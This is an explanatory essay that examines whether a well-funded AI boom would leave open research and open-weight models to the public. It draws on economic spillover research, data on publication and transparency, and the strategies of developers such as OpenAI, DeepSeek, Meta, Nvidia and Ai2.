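# Would a well-funded AI field leave behind open research and open models, and would that be good for society?

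## The argument and the terms it needs

The main product of an artificial intelligence (AI) company is a model, a computer program that learns from very large collections of text, images or code and can then write, answer questions or carry out tasks. Building models is expensive. Four large technology companies planned to spend more than $740 billion on data centres in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Nobody yet knows whether customers will pay enough to cover that spending.

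Not everything that this money buys stays with the buyer. Researchers at the companies publish some of their findings, and several companies let anyone download finished models free of charge. Some writers infer that the public will be left with something valuable even if investors lose much of their money. The inference rests on four claims, each of which can fail:

1. Large investment produces new knowledge and new models. It might instead go mostly into buildings, chips and electricity that yield little of lasting interest.
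2. Part of the knowledge and some of the models become public. Companies might keep the best of both to themselves.
3. What became public stays useful if the investment shrinks. Models might age quickly, or cost too much to run.
4. The public is better off for having it. The harm that people do with open models, or the damage from a crash, might outweigh the gain.

Doubts about the four claims compound. A reader who gives each claim an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴). This figure is only an illustration, because the claims are matters of degree. Some research will certainly be published, but people disagree about how much and how valuable it will be.

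### How a model is made, copied and run

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

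Training is the search for good weights, which start out random. The developer's computers run the program on a passage of real text and measure how much probability it gave to the token that came next. They then calculate which small change to each weight would have raised that probability, make all the changes at once and go on to the next passage. This continues for trillions of tokens. Further training on examples of good answers, and on tasks with checkable results, turns the text predictor into an assistant.

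Training a large model is expensive because it takes so much computing. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, and running the model takes about two. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs about 2 × 10¹⁴, so the training run takes as much computing as thirty billion answers. Developers also pay for data, salaries and failed experiments. *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) repeats a report that a single family of models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, cost $10 billion to develop. That figure is second-hand and could be far off.

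Copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. But running the model requires holding the weights in the fast memory of specialised chips, and a chip with 80 gigabytes would hold less than a thirtieth of them. Models with a few billion weights run on a laptop, but anyone who inherits a large model for free still has to find the machines to run it and pay for the power.

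### What can be open

A developer can publish its training code, its training data, the finished model's weights and papers describing its methods. It can release any of these and withhold the rest, and its practice can change. OpenAI published the paper, weights and code of its first GPT model, released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and kept GPT-3 entirely closed, as Scott Logic's *The Rise of Open Weights* recounts. A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or a licensed host.

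Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3, whether or not the developer publishes anything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so that others can study and repeat the training. One example is Olmo 3, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, makes the same distinction but calls fully open models "open source", and adds that some models fall in between. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, publishes much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

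The difference affects what would survive a crash. People who hold the weights can run the model on their own machines, adapt it with further training, and keep using it whatever happens to the company that made it. Users of a hosted model depend on the company to keep offering it. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* points out that when Anthropic retired two Claude models from its service in 2026, every application built on them had to move to another model or break. But nobody can tell from the weights alone what the model learned from, and a developer who wants to train a better version from scratch needs the recipe.

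Few developers publish everything needed to reproduce their models. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for information about training data, but none of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) provided it. Some of the most complete releases come from non-commercial developers. These include the Allen Institute, a non-profit, and Mozilla's own example, a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Such releases are hard to count as something private investment left behind, although their makers surely learned from privately funded research.

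Licences can also limit what people may do with an open-weight model. Some are permissive and let anyone use, alter and sell the model, while others set conditions. Lambert notes that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million, and that courts have not yet tested many such terms.

### Spillovers and public goods

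In economics, a spillover is a benefit from an investment that goes to people who did not pay for it. For example, when a shopkeeper hangs a bright lamp over the door to attract customers, the neighbours can walk home along a lit pavement. The light on the pavement is also a public good, because one walker leaves no less of it for the next, and the shopkeeper cannot easily keep anyone out.

Published research fits this description well, and so do weights under a permissive licence. A download leaves the original intact, and no company can recall the copies. But unlike the shopkeeper, who cannot light the doorway without lighting the street, an AI company can sell the use of a model and keep its weights secret. The spillover from open models therefore depends on someone deciding to publish each new model. Computing power is not a public good, because a chip busy with one person's question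 cannot serve another's. If a company goes bankrupt, its published weights may remain available, but somebody has to pay for the computing power to run them.

Spillovers can also arise when nothing is open. In October 2025, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos defended the AI boom by comparing it with the biotechnology bubble of the 1990s. The Hill reported him saying that investors in that bubble lost their money and society got several lifesaving drugs. A drug is not a public good, because only one patient can swallow a given pill and a pharmacy can refuse to hand it over. Bezos's argument therefore extends beyond public goods, and would hold even if AI companies published nothing and merely sold something useful.

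### Who has made the argument

In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow (2023) asked whether an AI crash would leave anything behind, as some investment bubbles do. The fraudulent telecoms company WorldCom left optical fibre in the ground that people still use, while cryptocurrency, in his view, will leave little except a few programmers with good security habits. He thought the outcome for AI would depend on whether paying customers could cover the cost of running the largest models, and he doubted they could. Even someone who bought a bankrupt firm's model and servers for almost nothing would have to pay for the electricity used by every query. Small models that run on ordinary computers would survive. But developers had derived them from big models, so if developers stopped making big models, they would also lose their source of better small ones.

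When Doctorow was writing, enthusiasts could describe the downloadable models as toys. That description no longer fits. Kimi K3 is large, and in October 2026 the French company Mistral published the trillion weights of its Large 4 model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier. If the developers went bankrupt, people would still have the copies they had downloaded. But the worries about running costs and where successors would come from remain.

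*The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025), a post on Doctorow's blog Pluralistic, contains a more hopeful list. Doctorow would not be surprised if none of the giant models stayed online after a crash, but expects people to salvage open models, skilled programmers and cheap chips from bankruptcy sales. Doctorow also thinks the open models have a lot of room to improve, because the American companies that released them impressed investors by using a lot of computing and so had little reason to make them efficient. One example is a voice assistant that can explain a dishwasher's manual while running on a chip that costs a few dollars. The claim about motives is conjecture, and the same post describes Chinese developers as already working hard to make their models efficient because American export controls deny them the best chips. Where that is true, some of the easy gains have already been made.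 According to the review *Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety*, Doctorow's 2026 book again predicts that light, locally run open models will be what remains.

The economist Brad DeLong is more confident. In *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse* (2025), he argues that Google, Facebook and Amazon are spending on AI chiefly to defend their monopolies in search, social networks and shopping. He predicts they will offer good-enough AI for almost nothing rather than let a newcomer grow rich enough to threaten them. Companies that depend on selling AI will then struggle, while better models, improved power grids, second-hand chips and open code spread through the economy as "useful compost". In *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About* (2025), Smith similarly suggests that AI could work and spread very fast without making a profit.

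DeLong's mechanism supports the prediction of cheap AI better than that of open AI. A free chatbot from Google is still a closed model, and if Google withdraws it the public keeps nothing. DeLong also attaches two conditions. People must be able to stop the free services from harvesting their attention, and the money must come overwhelmingly from shareholders rather than lenders, because defaults on debt can spread a crash well beyond those who made the bet. The debt condition looks less likely to hold than it did in December 2025, since a year later Global Rift described the build-out as debt-fuelled.

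Nesta, a British innovation foundation, treats the legacy of an AI bust as a problem for governments. Chips make up about 60% of the cost of a data centre and last only a few years, so a bust would leave less durable equipment than the railway and telecoms busts did. In Nesta's *What is left if the AI bubble bursts?*, Laurie Smith therefore looks for other legacies and identifies eight possible ones, including new power supply, datasets, spare computing capacity, and the repairs organisations make to old computer systems to use AI. Open models and skilled people together form another of the eight. Smith suggests that governments make datasets easy to transfer, perhaps through public data trusts, and decide in advance how they could acquire decommissioned AI clusters for non-commercial use. Acquiring the clusters would partly address Doctorow's worry about running costs, provided that public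 money then paid for the electricity.

None of these three writes as a seller of AI, but some other advocates of openness do sell it. Nvidia and Microsoft, for example, were among the signatories of a July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights. Artzi (2026) complains in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow.

### Would it happen, and would it be good?

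Whether open research and open models would outlast the boom is a separate question from whether society would be better off for having them, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the other. For example, in a December 2025 lecture, Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Criticizing AI*, Doctorow expects a crash to leave plenty of useful tools but still wants the bubble to burst as soon as possible. Doctorow says people would have been pleasantly surprised by the same tools, and called them "plugins", if they had come out of a few years of unhurried tinkering.

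Open research and models could survive a crash and still be the smaller part of what it leaves behind. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, suggests that the most enduring legacy may be the disruption that follows a financial crisis, along with the cost of data centres and chips that nobody needs any more. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a bust could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals. The public would then keep the model weights it had downloaded, but a few companies would gain more control over most of the rest of the field.

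The answer also depends on what we compare the boom with. Compared with the same boom kept secret, open research and open models are a gain unless releasing them does harm of its own. Compared with no boom at all, they have to make up for the savings that people lost. Doctorow thinks the world would have been better off without WorldCom, even if that meant going without its fibre. A government can take the spending as given when deciding whether to encourage open release, because companies are already spending the money, but not when deciding whether to subsidise more spending.

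## How much privately funded AI research becomes public

Companies fund research to profit from it, but some of the knowledge reaches people who did not pay, because a company cannot keep all the value of what it discovers, even if it tries. Economists have offered this explanation since around 1960.

Richard Nelson's *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) argues that nobody knows in advance what basic research will turn up, and that the result is often most useful in a business the company is not in. A large company with many product lines is more likely to use what it finds, but even then much of the benefit goes elsewhere. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is an example. Eight researchers working at Google published it in 2017 as a way to translate text, and OpenAI built its business on it.

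Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) adds that information is expensive to find and almost free to copy. It is also hard to sell, because a buyer wants to know what the information is before paying for it, and once told, already has it. Patents help only in part, because a company that uses a discovery in a product reveals something about it, and employees take what they know to their next job. Arrow saw a loss even where secrecy works, because other people who could have used the information at no extra cost go without it. But if everyone could use it for free, companies would have little reason to look for it.

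### How large the spillovers are

*Who Gains from Innovation?* (NBER, 2004) summarises the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. His model links productivity growth to profits above the normal return on investment. Innovators captured about 7% of the benefit in the first year, and that share then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and competitors imitated the product or replaced it with a better one.

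A simplified calculation shows how a 7% share in the first year becomes 2.2% of an innovation's total value. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society for ever. At an illustrative discount rate of 9% a year, that is worth about $1,210 today. The innovator earns $7 in the first year, and this falls by 20% a year, to $5.60 in the second year and $4.48 in the third. All the innovator's earnings are worth about $26 today, which is 2.2% of $1,210. Without the 20% decay, the innovator's share would stay at 7%.

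Nordhaus applied the same reasoning to the technology shares of the late 1990s. If the new companies could keep 90% of the value they created, a rise of about $6 trillion in their market value made sense, which is close to what happened. Under the historical estimates, they could expect to keep only about $400 billion. Nordhaus speculated that part of the bubble arose because investors overestimated how much of the benefit companies could keep. If AI investors are making the same mistake, they are paying for benefits that will go mostly to other people, which is roughly what the optimists about an AI bust predict.

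The estimate is an average over a whole economy, and drug companies with strong patents keep far more of the value they create than weather forecasters do. We can also learn little from it about openness. Most of the other 97.8% reaches people as cheaper or better products, and buying a cheap computer does not teach someone how to make a chip. Nordhaus's estimate therefore supports Jeff Bezos's claim that society gets useful products out of a bubble more than it supports the claim that society gets open research.

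A different method comes closer to measuring the spread of knowledge. When one company does research, companies that use similar technology can learn from it, and companies that sell similar products lose customers to that company. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated these effects by measuring how close American companies were in technology, based on the classes they patent in, and in the market, based on the industries they sell in.

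Closeness in technology is a number between 0 and 1. If Tᵢ is the list of shares of company i's patents that fall in each class, then

closeness of i and j = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| × |Tⱼ|),

where the top line multiplies the two lists class by class and adds up the products, and the bottom line scales the answer so that identical lists score 1. A company with half its patents in chips and half in software scores about 0.71 against a company that patents only in software. To find the pool of outside knowledge available to a company, the economists multiply every other company's accumulated research spending by its closeness and add up the results. They then check whether companies do better when this pool grows.

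Bloom and colleagues found that the gain to society from research spending was at least twice the gain to the company that paid for it. A simple correlation between spending and earnings could mislead, because a promising new technology might lead every company in a field to spend more and earn more at once. The researchers therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter what research costs a company without making its field more promising. Smaller companies generated less for others, because they tend to work in technological niches where few other companies can use what they find.

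Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 companies and data up to 2015. They estimated that an additional dollar of research returns 13.6% to the company and 57.7% to society. So if a company spends another $100 million, each year it gains about $13.6 million and everyone else gains about $44.1 million. A company whose shareholders insist on 15% would turn the project down, despite the much larger return to society. The ratio of social to private returns had risen from three to about four. One supporting result is less secure than the rest, because when they relied only on tax changes, the link between outside research and a company's market value fell by two-thirds, although the link with productivity held up.

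These estimates make it unlikely that AI companies will keep everything they learn to themselves. But every company in the sample had applied for patents, which are public documents, and an AI laboratory that relies on trade secrets may leak less. The studies also measure spillovers to other companies, and knowledge can spread among competitors and make them more productive without becoming public.

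*Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) found that companies published more research when they used it themselves and less when their rivals did. The study linked about 800,000 scientific papers from companies to the patents that cite them, for 1980 to 2015. It treated a citation in a company's own patents as a sign that the company was using its research, and a citation in a competitor's patents as a sign that the competitor was. Because the study measured research by counting papers, it is hard to distinguish companies that did less research from those that stopped publishing it, but either way the public gets less to read. If competitors make heavy use of a company's published research now, the company may therefore publish less later, especially in a field like AI, where several companies sell close substitutes.

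### How knowledge gets out of an AI company

Papers are the most useful way for private research to reach the public, because a good one explains a method well enough for a stranger to use it. The transformer spread this way, and also through researchers changing jobs. The eight Google researchers who introduced it had all left the company by 2023, several of them to found AI companies, and former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. California, where much of the American industry works, makes such moves easier by not enforcing contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

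When staff leave AI companies, the benefit goes mostly to other companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, so universities are also losing the people who could teach students what the companies know. A crash might reverse some of this, because engineers who lost their jobs would take unpublished methods to smaller companies, universities and public projects. However, whoever bought a bankrupt laboratory's trade secrets could try to enforce them.

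Companies publish a great deal of code. PyTorch, which many researchers use to build and train models, came from Facebook but now belongs to an independent foundation, so it would survive if Facebook lost interest. Houssard examined about 9,250 AI papers with linked code and found that teams mixing company and university researchers did better than others with both their papers and their software. Those teams also tended to choose questions that companies care about. Code written only for a paper is often less useful than its availability suggests. Houssard cites studies across many fields that found academic code was mostly badly maintained and often did not run.

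Companies have the most difficulty hiding what their products reveal about their research. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it showed that a model could do much better at mathematics and programming by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI described the training only in general terms and hid the full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability, and explained how to train one. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers, rewarded it automatically for getting them right, and let it learn to reason at length on its own. It is hard to know how much o1 helped, since other groups were already trying similar things, but its release showed everyone that the idea was commercially valuable. Competitors can also train a model on a product's answers, which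 is called distillation.

### What companies publish at conferences

The research that does come out has become much easier to reuse. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) examined all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. They used a language model to look for seven kinds of information in each paper, including links to code, publicly available data and a description of the computers used. They developed the questions for the model on 400 papers already labelled by hand, and later checked 160 randomly chosen results themselves.

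Among papers that reported experiments, the share providing both code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024, while the share providing neither fell from 29% to 4%. Most of the change was in code, which 13% of papers linked to at the start and 69% at the end, whereas two-thirds of papers already used open data in 2014. Over the same period, the conferences grew from about 1,200 papers a year to about 12,000. The improvement began before several of them introduced checklists to encourage better documentation, and it did not generally speed up afterwards, so it looks more like a change in researchers' habits than compliance with a rule.

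Coakley and colleagues also estimate that independent researchers could reproduce 64% of the experimental papers from 2024, up from 28% in 2014. This estimate is less reliable than their count of links to code, because its success rates come from only 22 papers. In an earlier study, researchers reproduced six of seven papers that came with code and data (86%), and five of fifteen that came with data alone (33%). In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% had only data, which gives 0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33, or about 0.64. The count of links also has limits, since it treats a fragment of a program like a complete one, and the language model did not check whether the links worked.

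The share of papers in this literature with at least one industry author was higher in 2024 than in 2014, but had fallen noticeably from a peak between 2018 and 2021. The total grew so fast that the number of these papers may not have fallen. Before 2018, papers with industry authors were usually documented less well than purely academic papers, but since then they have usually been documented better. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that is academic in character or no longer gives them an advantage, and that such work is easy to document fully.

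Company funding of papers rose and then fell, as authorship did. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, counted papers at ten leading conferences that thank a company for funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then slipped to 9% in 2022, when the data end. They warn that companies may be publishing more on their own websites instead, which conference counts would miss. This is a serious possibility, since OpenAI and Anthropic have long released much of their work that way.

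*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 works on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, dated between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers collected them from a large index of publications and from the papers and research posts on the OpenAI and Anthropic websites. They found some evidence that public research declined across the board from 2023 to 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. Heikkilä and Morris reported in the Financial Times in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun to hold back strategically important papers on generative AI for six months. Strauss and colleagues think the fall also reflects DeepMind's change from a pure research group to one responsible for a product, Gemini.

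A one-year fall at one company is weak evidence of a trend, but this company matters more than most. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' employers and found that Google DeepMind's work had received 69,453 citations, more than the work of the top four universities combined. OpenAI's share came to only 64 papers, but they averaged 278 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. If such companies withheld a few papers, other researchers could lose more than if a thousand ordinary ones were withheld.

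Only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes issues that arise once people are using a model, such as medical and financial uses, misinformation or the persuasion of users. The universities' share was slightly higher, at 6%, but they lack the records of real conversations that companies hold. Strauss and colleagues argue that it is economically rational for companies to stay silent, since detailed records could expose them to lawsuits. If so, more investment would not by itself lead companies to publish more on these issues.

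### What companies disclose about their models

A reader could learn a lot from 12,000 papers a year and still be unable to build a leading model. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), covers 95 notable models from 2025, using a list kept by the research group Epoch AI. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of them and released it as open source for only 4. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as had unreleased code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how many weights their most resource-intensive models have, how much data they were trained on or how long the training took.

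The exact numbers depend on which models Epoch AI judges notable, but that cannot explain so large a contrast with the conference papers. Most academic AI research is now largely open, while almost none of the recipes for leading models are. Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 models and universities working alone produced one, so openness at universities cannot supply the missing recipes.

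Another Stanford group, working with colleagues elsewhere, scores AI companies on 100 items that a developer could disclose, from the sources of its training data to the effects of its products, and awards a point for each adequate disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 37 points in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The rise and fall partly reflect changes in method. In 2024 the researchers began to ask companies for reports, and much of the rise came from facts that companies published in response. In 2025 the researchers rewrote many of the items, making several harder to satisfy, and added four companies, all of which scored below the average.

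The averages are therefore poor evidence of a trend, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions the changed criteria alongside the fall in the average score. Some details are harder to attribute to the new criteria. AI21 Labs did well overall, but it stopped disclosing how much computing and energy it used for training, which it had disclosed in 2024. Meta dropped from 60 points to 31, far more than Google or Amazon did under the same new rules. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), says that 74% of the companies the researchers approached in 2024 agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. As of July 2026, the site listed no later edition.

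In 2025, when all companies faced the same questions, IBM scored 95 and the AI company xAI scored 14. The gap suggests that companies have considerable choice about what they disclose. It also weakens the claim that competition makes disclosure impossible. However, IBM does not compete to build the most capable model, and it sells mainly to businesses, which may ask harder questions before buying.

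### How OpenAI stopped publishing its methods

OpenAI began with a promise of openness and later became less open. When its founders announced it as a non-profit in December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Not all of them saw this openness as permanent. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later made public, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as the company came closer to building advanced AI. In his view, the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and it was fine not to share the science.

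In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. A year later it created a for-profit arm to raise money for computing. For a while it continued to explain its methods even as it closed its models. The 2020 GPT-3 paper gave the model's number of weights, 175 billion, and a breakdown of its training data. In 2022 the company published a detailed account of how it used human ratings to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

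When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a technical report of about a hundred pages with many test results. It said it was leaving out the model's size and design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight each reason carried, because either would justify withholding the same details. The earlier statements show that at least some of the founders had the safety argument in mind well before there was much revenue to protect, though there was plenty by 2023.

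Companies have a stronger commercial reason to keep research secret when progress comes from better methods, because a published paper can save a competitor years of work. If models improved only because companies bought more chips, a published method would be of little use to anyone who could not afford the chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given ability to about a sixth each year.

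On that estimate, a laboratory with the latest methods might train a model with 10²⁶ operations, while one whose methods were a year old would need 6 × 10²⁶ to match it. If the first run cost $100 million, the second would cost about $600 million at the same prices. Even a six-month delay in publication, like the one reported at DeepMind, would multiply the computing a competitor needs by about 2.4 (the square root of six). These are upper limits, because competitors also make their own discoveries and hire people who know the unpublished methods. Kaplan adds that computing is still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a laboratory short of chips could not test enough ideas to keep up anyway.

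The same arithmetic makes publication more valuable to everyone else. A method that cuts the cost of training by five-sixths helps a university greatly, and would still do so after a crash. Arrow's problem has worsened as methods have improved, because the knowledge that would help the public most is also the knowledge a company loses most by sharing.

### Published results and published methods

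Laboratories can publish impressive research and keep this advantage by releasing what a model found while saying little about how they made the model. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (The Decoder, May 2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operations on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras blog, December 2026) reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

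Both proofs are public goods in the full sense. A mathematician can check every step, teach the argument and build on it without knowing anything about the model that produced it. But when a company announces that an unreleased model scored 90% on a test, outsiders can't check the score or do anything with it except conclude that such a score is possible. Even a proof does not show how to produce the next one. If the companies closed, mathematicians would still have the theorems, but to find more with the same kind of model, someone would need the weights or would have to work out the training method again.

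The number of papers or discoveries can rise even as AI developers largely stop publishing their methods. AI investment could therefore produce many public results in science and mathematics but little open research on AI itself.

### Laboratories that still explain their methods

Several Chinese companies publish most of what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model gives the model's size (671 billion weights), its design, the amount of training text (14.8 trillion tokens), the type of chip and the computing time. It puts the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million and states that this excludes earlier research and experiments. The R1 report that followed includes a section on approaches that did not work, which can save other researchers as much time as a description of what did.

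DeepSeek nonetheless scored only 32 on the transparency index, and Alibaba, another prolific Chinese publisher of models, only 26, largely because the index covers far more than methods. Its researchers also ask where the data came from, who labelled it and on what terms, how much energy the company used and what happens once people have the model. Wan and colleagues found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged just 30 points. Engineers can learn a lot from DeepSeek's reports about how to train a better model, but authors can't use them to find out whether DeepSeek trained on a particular book.

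The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, answers both kinds of question with its fully open Olmo models. Outsiders can search the training data for questions that later appear in tests. Wan and colleagues found that none of the thirteen companies they scored adequately disclosed this overlap, which can make a model seem more capable than it is. Olmo's methods also work well. Stanford HAI reports that the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo 3.1 matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly ninety times fewer weights, and credits careful selection and cleaning of the training data. The comparison covers only some benchmarks, and Grok 4 dates from 2025, but a public method for getting this close with a much smaller model is still valuable.

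Private money pays for part of Ai2's work. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together committed $152 million to Ai2's open models, slightly more than half of it from Nvidia.

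## Why companies give model weights away, and when they stop

Nvidia helps pay for models that Ai2 gives away, and it also publishes its own Nemotron models. It can afford to do this, even with shareholders to satisfy, because it earns its money from chips, which everyone who runs a free model needs.

Complements are products that people use together. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other. Suppose a closed developer charges $100 for a job that takes $40 of computing. Only customers who value the job at $100 or more will buy it. If someone publishes an equally good model, the job costs $40, and customers who value it at $50 will buy it too. The closed developer loses business, while chipmakers sell more computing.

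*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) gives a second reason for Nvidia to support open models. OpenAI and Anthropic are big customers but want to depend less on Nvidia's chips, partly by designing their own. People who run open models could eventually replace them as Nvidia's main customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicised the July 2026 letter in favour of open weights while the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models. Forlini points out that everyone who spoke against the ban had a business interest in preventing it. For example, the software company Replit builds its product on other companies' models, so it saves money when models get cheaper.

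Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, gives away the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers to host and run them on its cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement as an example. Other cloud companies can host the same weights, so Alibaba still has to compete on price and convenience. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, sells a service for adapting open models. In July 2026 it released one of its own, Inkling, with 975 billion weights and a permissive licence.

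Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had no chips or cloud services to sell. It makes its money from advertising, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that selling access to models was not its business. He also complained about having to build iPhone apps under Apple's rules. Meta might have had to accept a rival's rules again if one company had controlled the best AI models. A good free model kept one of Meta's inputs cheap and made it harder for rivals to charge high prices for their models.

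### What a late entrant gains

A company with few paying customers loses little by giving its model away, and it may reach people who would never have bought its service. Many American and European businesses will not send their data to a company in China, but they can download a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot and run it on their own machines.

This strategy works for only a few companies. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, counts four substantial sellers of closed models and says the field of open models is far more crowded, with only the most successful getting any users. Lambert, who has worked on Ai2's Olmo models, expects many small and medium-sized developers to move to a niche or change their business.

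Openness also helps with hiring, because researchers like other people to see and use their work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company lost little by publishing and earned respect that helped it attract talented people. However, a company could get much of this benefit by publishing papers while keeping its best weights private.

Outside developers sometimes improve what a company releases. Within weeks of Meta's first Llama release in 2023, a programmer in Bulgaria had written software that ran it on a laptop, at no cost to Meta. Outsiders also publish adapted versions, training data and reports of failures, which the original developer can use when it trains its next model. Unlike volunteers working on the Linux operating system's code, they rarely improve the released weights in a way that everyone adopts.

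If enough people build on one family of models, it becomes a standard. Lambert says researchers in the United States and China used to run their experiments on Llama and now use Qwen by default. Their findings will probably be most useful to the developers of the next Qwen. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Many of these probably have few users, but programmers who write tools for open models still have to make sure those tools work with Qwen.

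### Governments and charities

A country whose businesses rely on a foreign company's service could lose access to it at any time. Lambert expects governments that want some independence to start from open models, because they have no other affordable way to enter the field. This gives the country that supplies the models influence. The US government's AI plan of July 2025 called for more American open models partly for that reason, and Chinese policy has also promoted open-source AI.

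Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models, fits this motive best among the large Chinese developers. It grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing, and several Chinese local governments have invested in it through state funds. But Z.ai is also a late entrant looking for customers, so it would have good commercial reasons to release weights even without official encouragement. Lambert thinks Chinese developers as a group benefit from building openly on one another's methods, whereas in Silicon Valley friends share such secrets in conversation.

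Ai2 exists to publish its research. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in 2014 to do research for the common good. It can publish everything because it has no flagship product to protect.

### Who paid, and what they have released

The companies below have different sources of money, and the source affects how long they can go on giving models away.

| Developer | Who pays | What it has released |
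|---|---|---|
| Meta | Advertisers | Llama weights from 2023 to 2025; no weights for Muse Spark (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Investors and customers | Two gpt-oss models (August 2025); its flagship models remain closed |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | V3, R1 and, in 2026, V4 |
| Alibaba | Its retail and cloud businesses | Many Qwen models, though it kept some of the largest closed |
| Moonshot AI | Private investors, including Alibaba | Kimi K3 (July 2026), followed by K3.1 Pro |
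| Z.ai | Private, state and stock-market investors | GLM models, including GLM 5 (February 2026) |
| Nvidia | Buyers of its chips | Nemotron weights and much of the training data |
| Thinking Machines | Private investors, including Nvidia | Inkling (July 2026) |
| Ai2 | Allen's philanthropy, the US government and Nvidia | Olmo weights, data and code |

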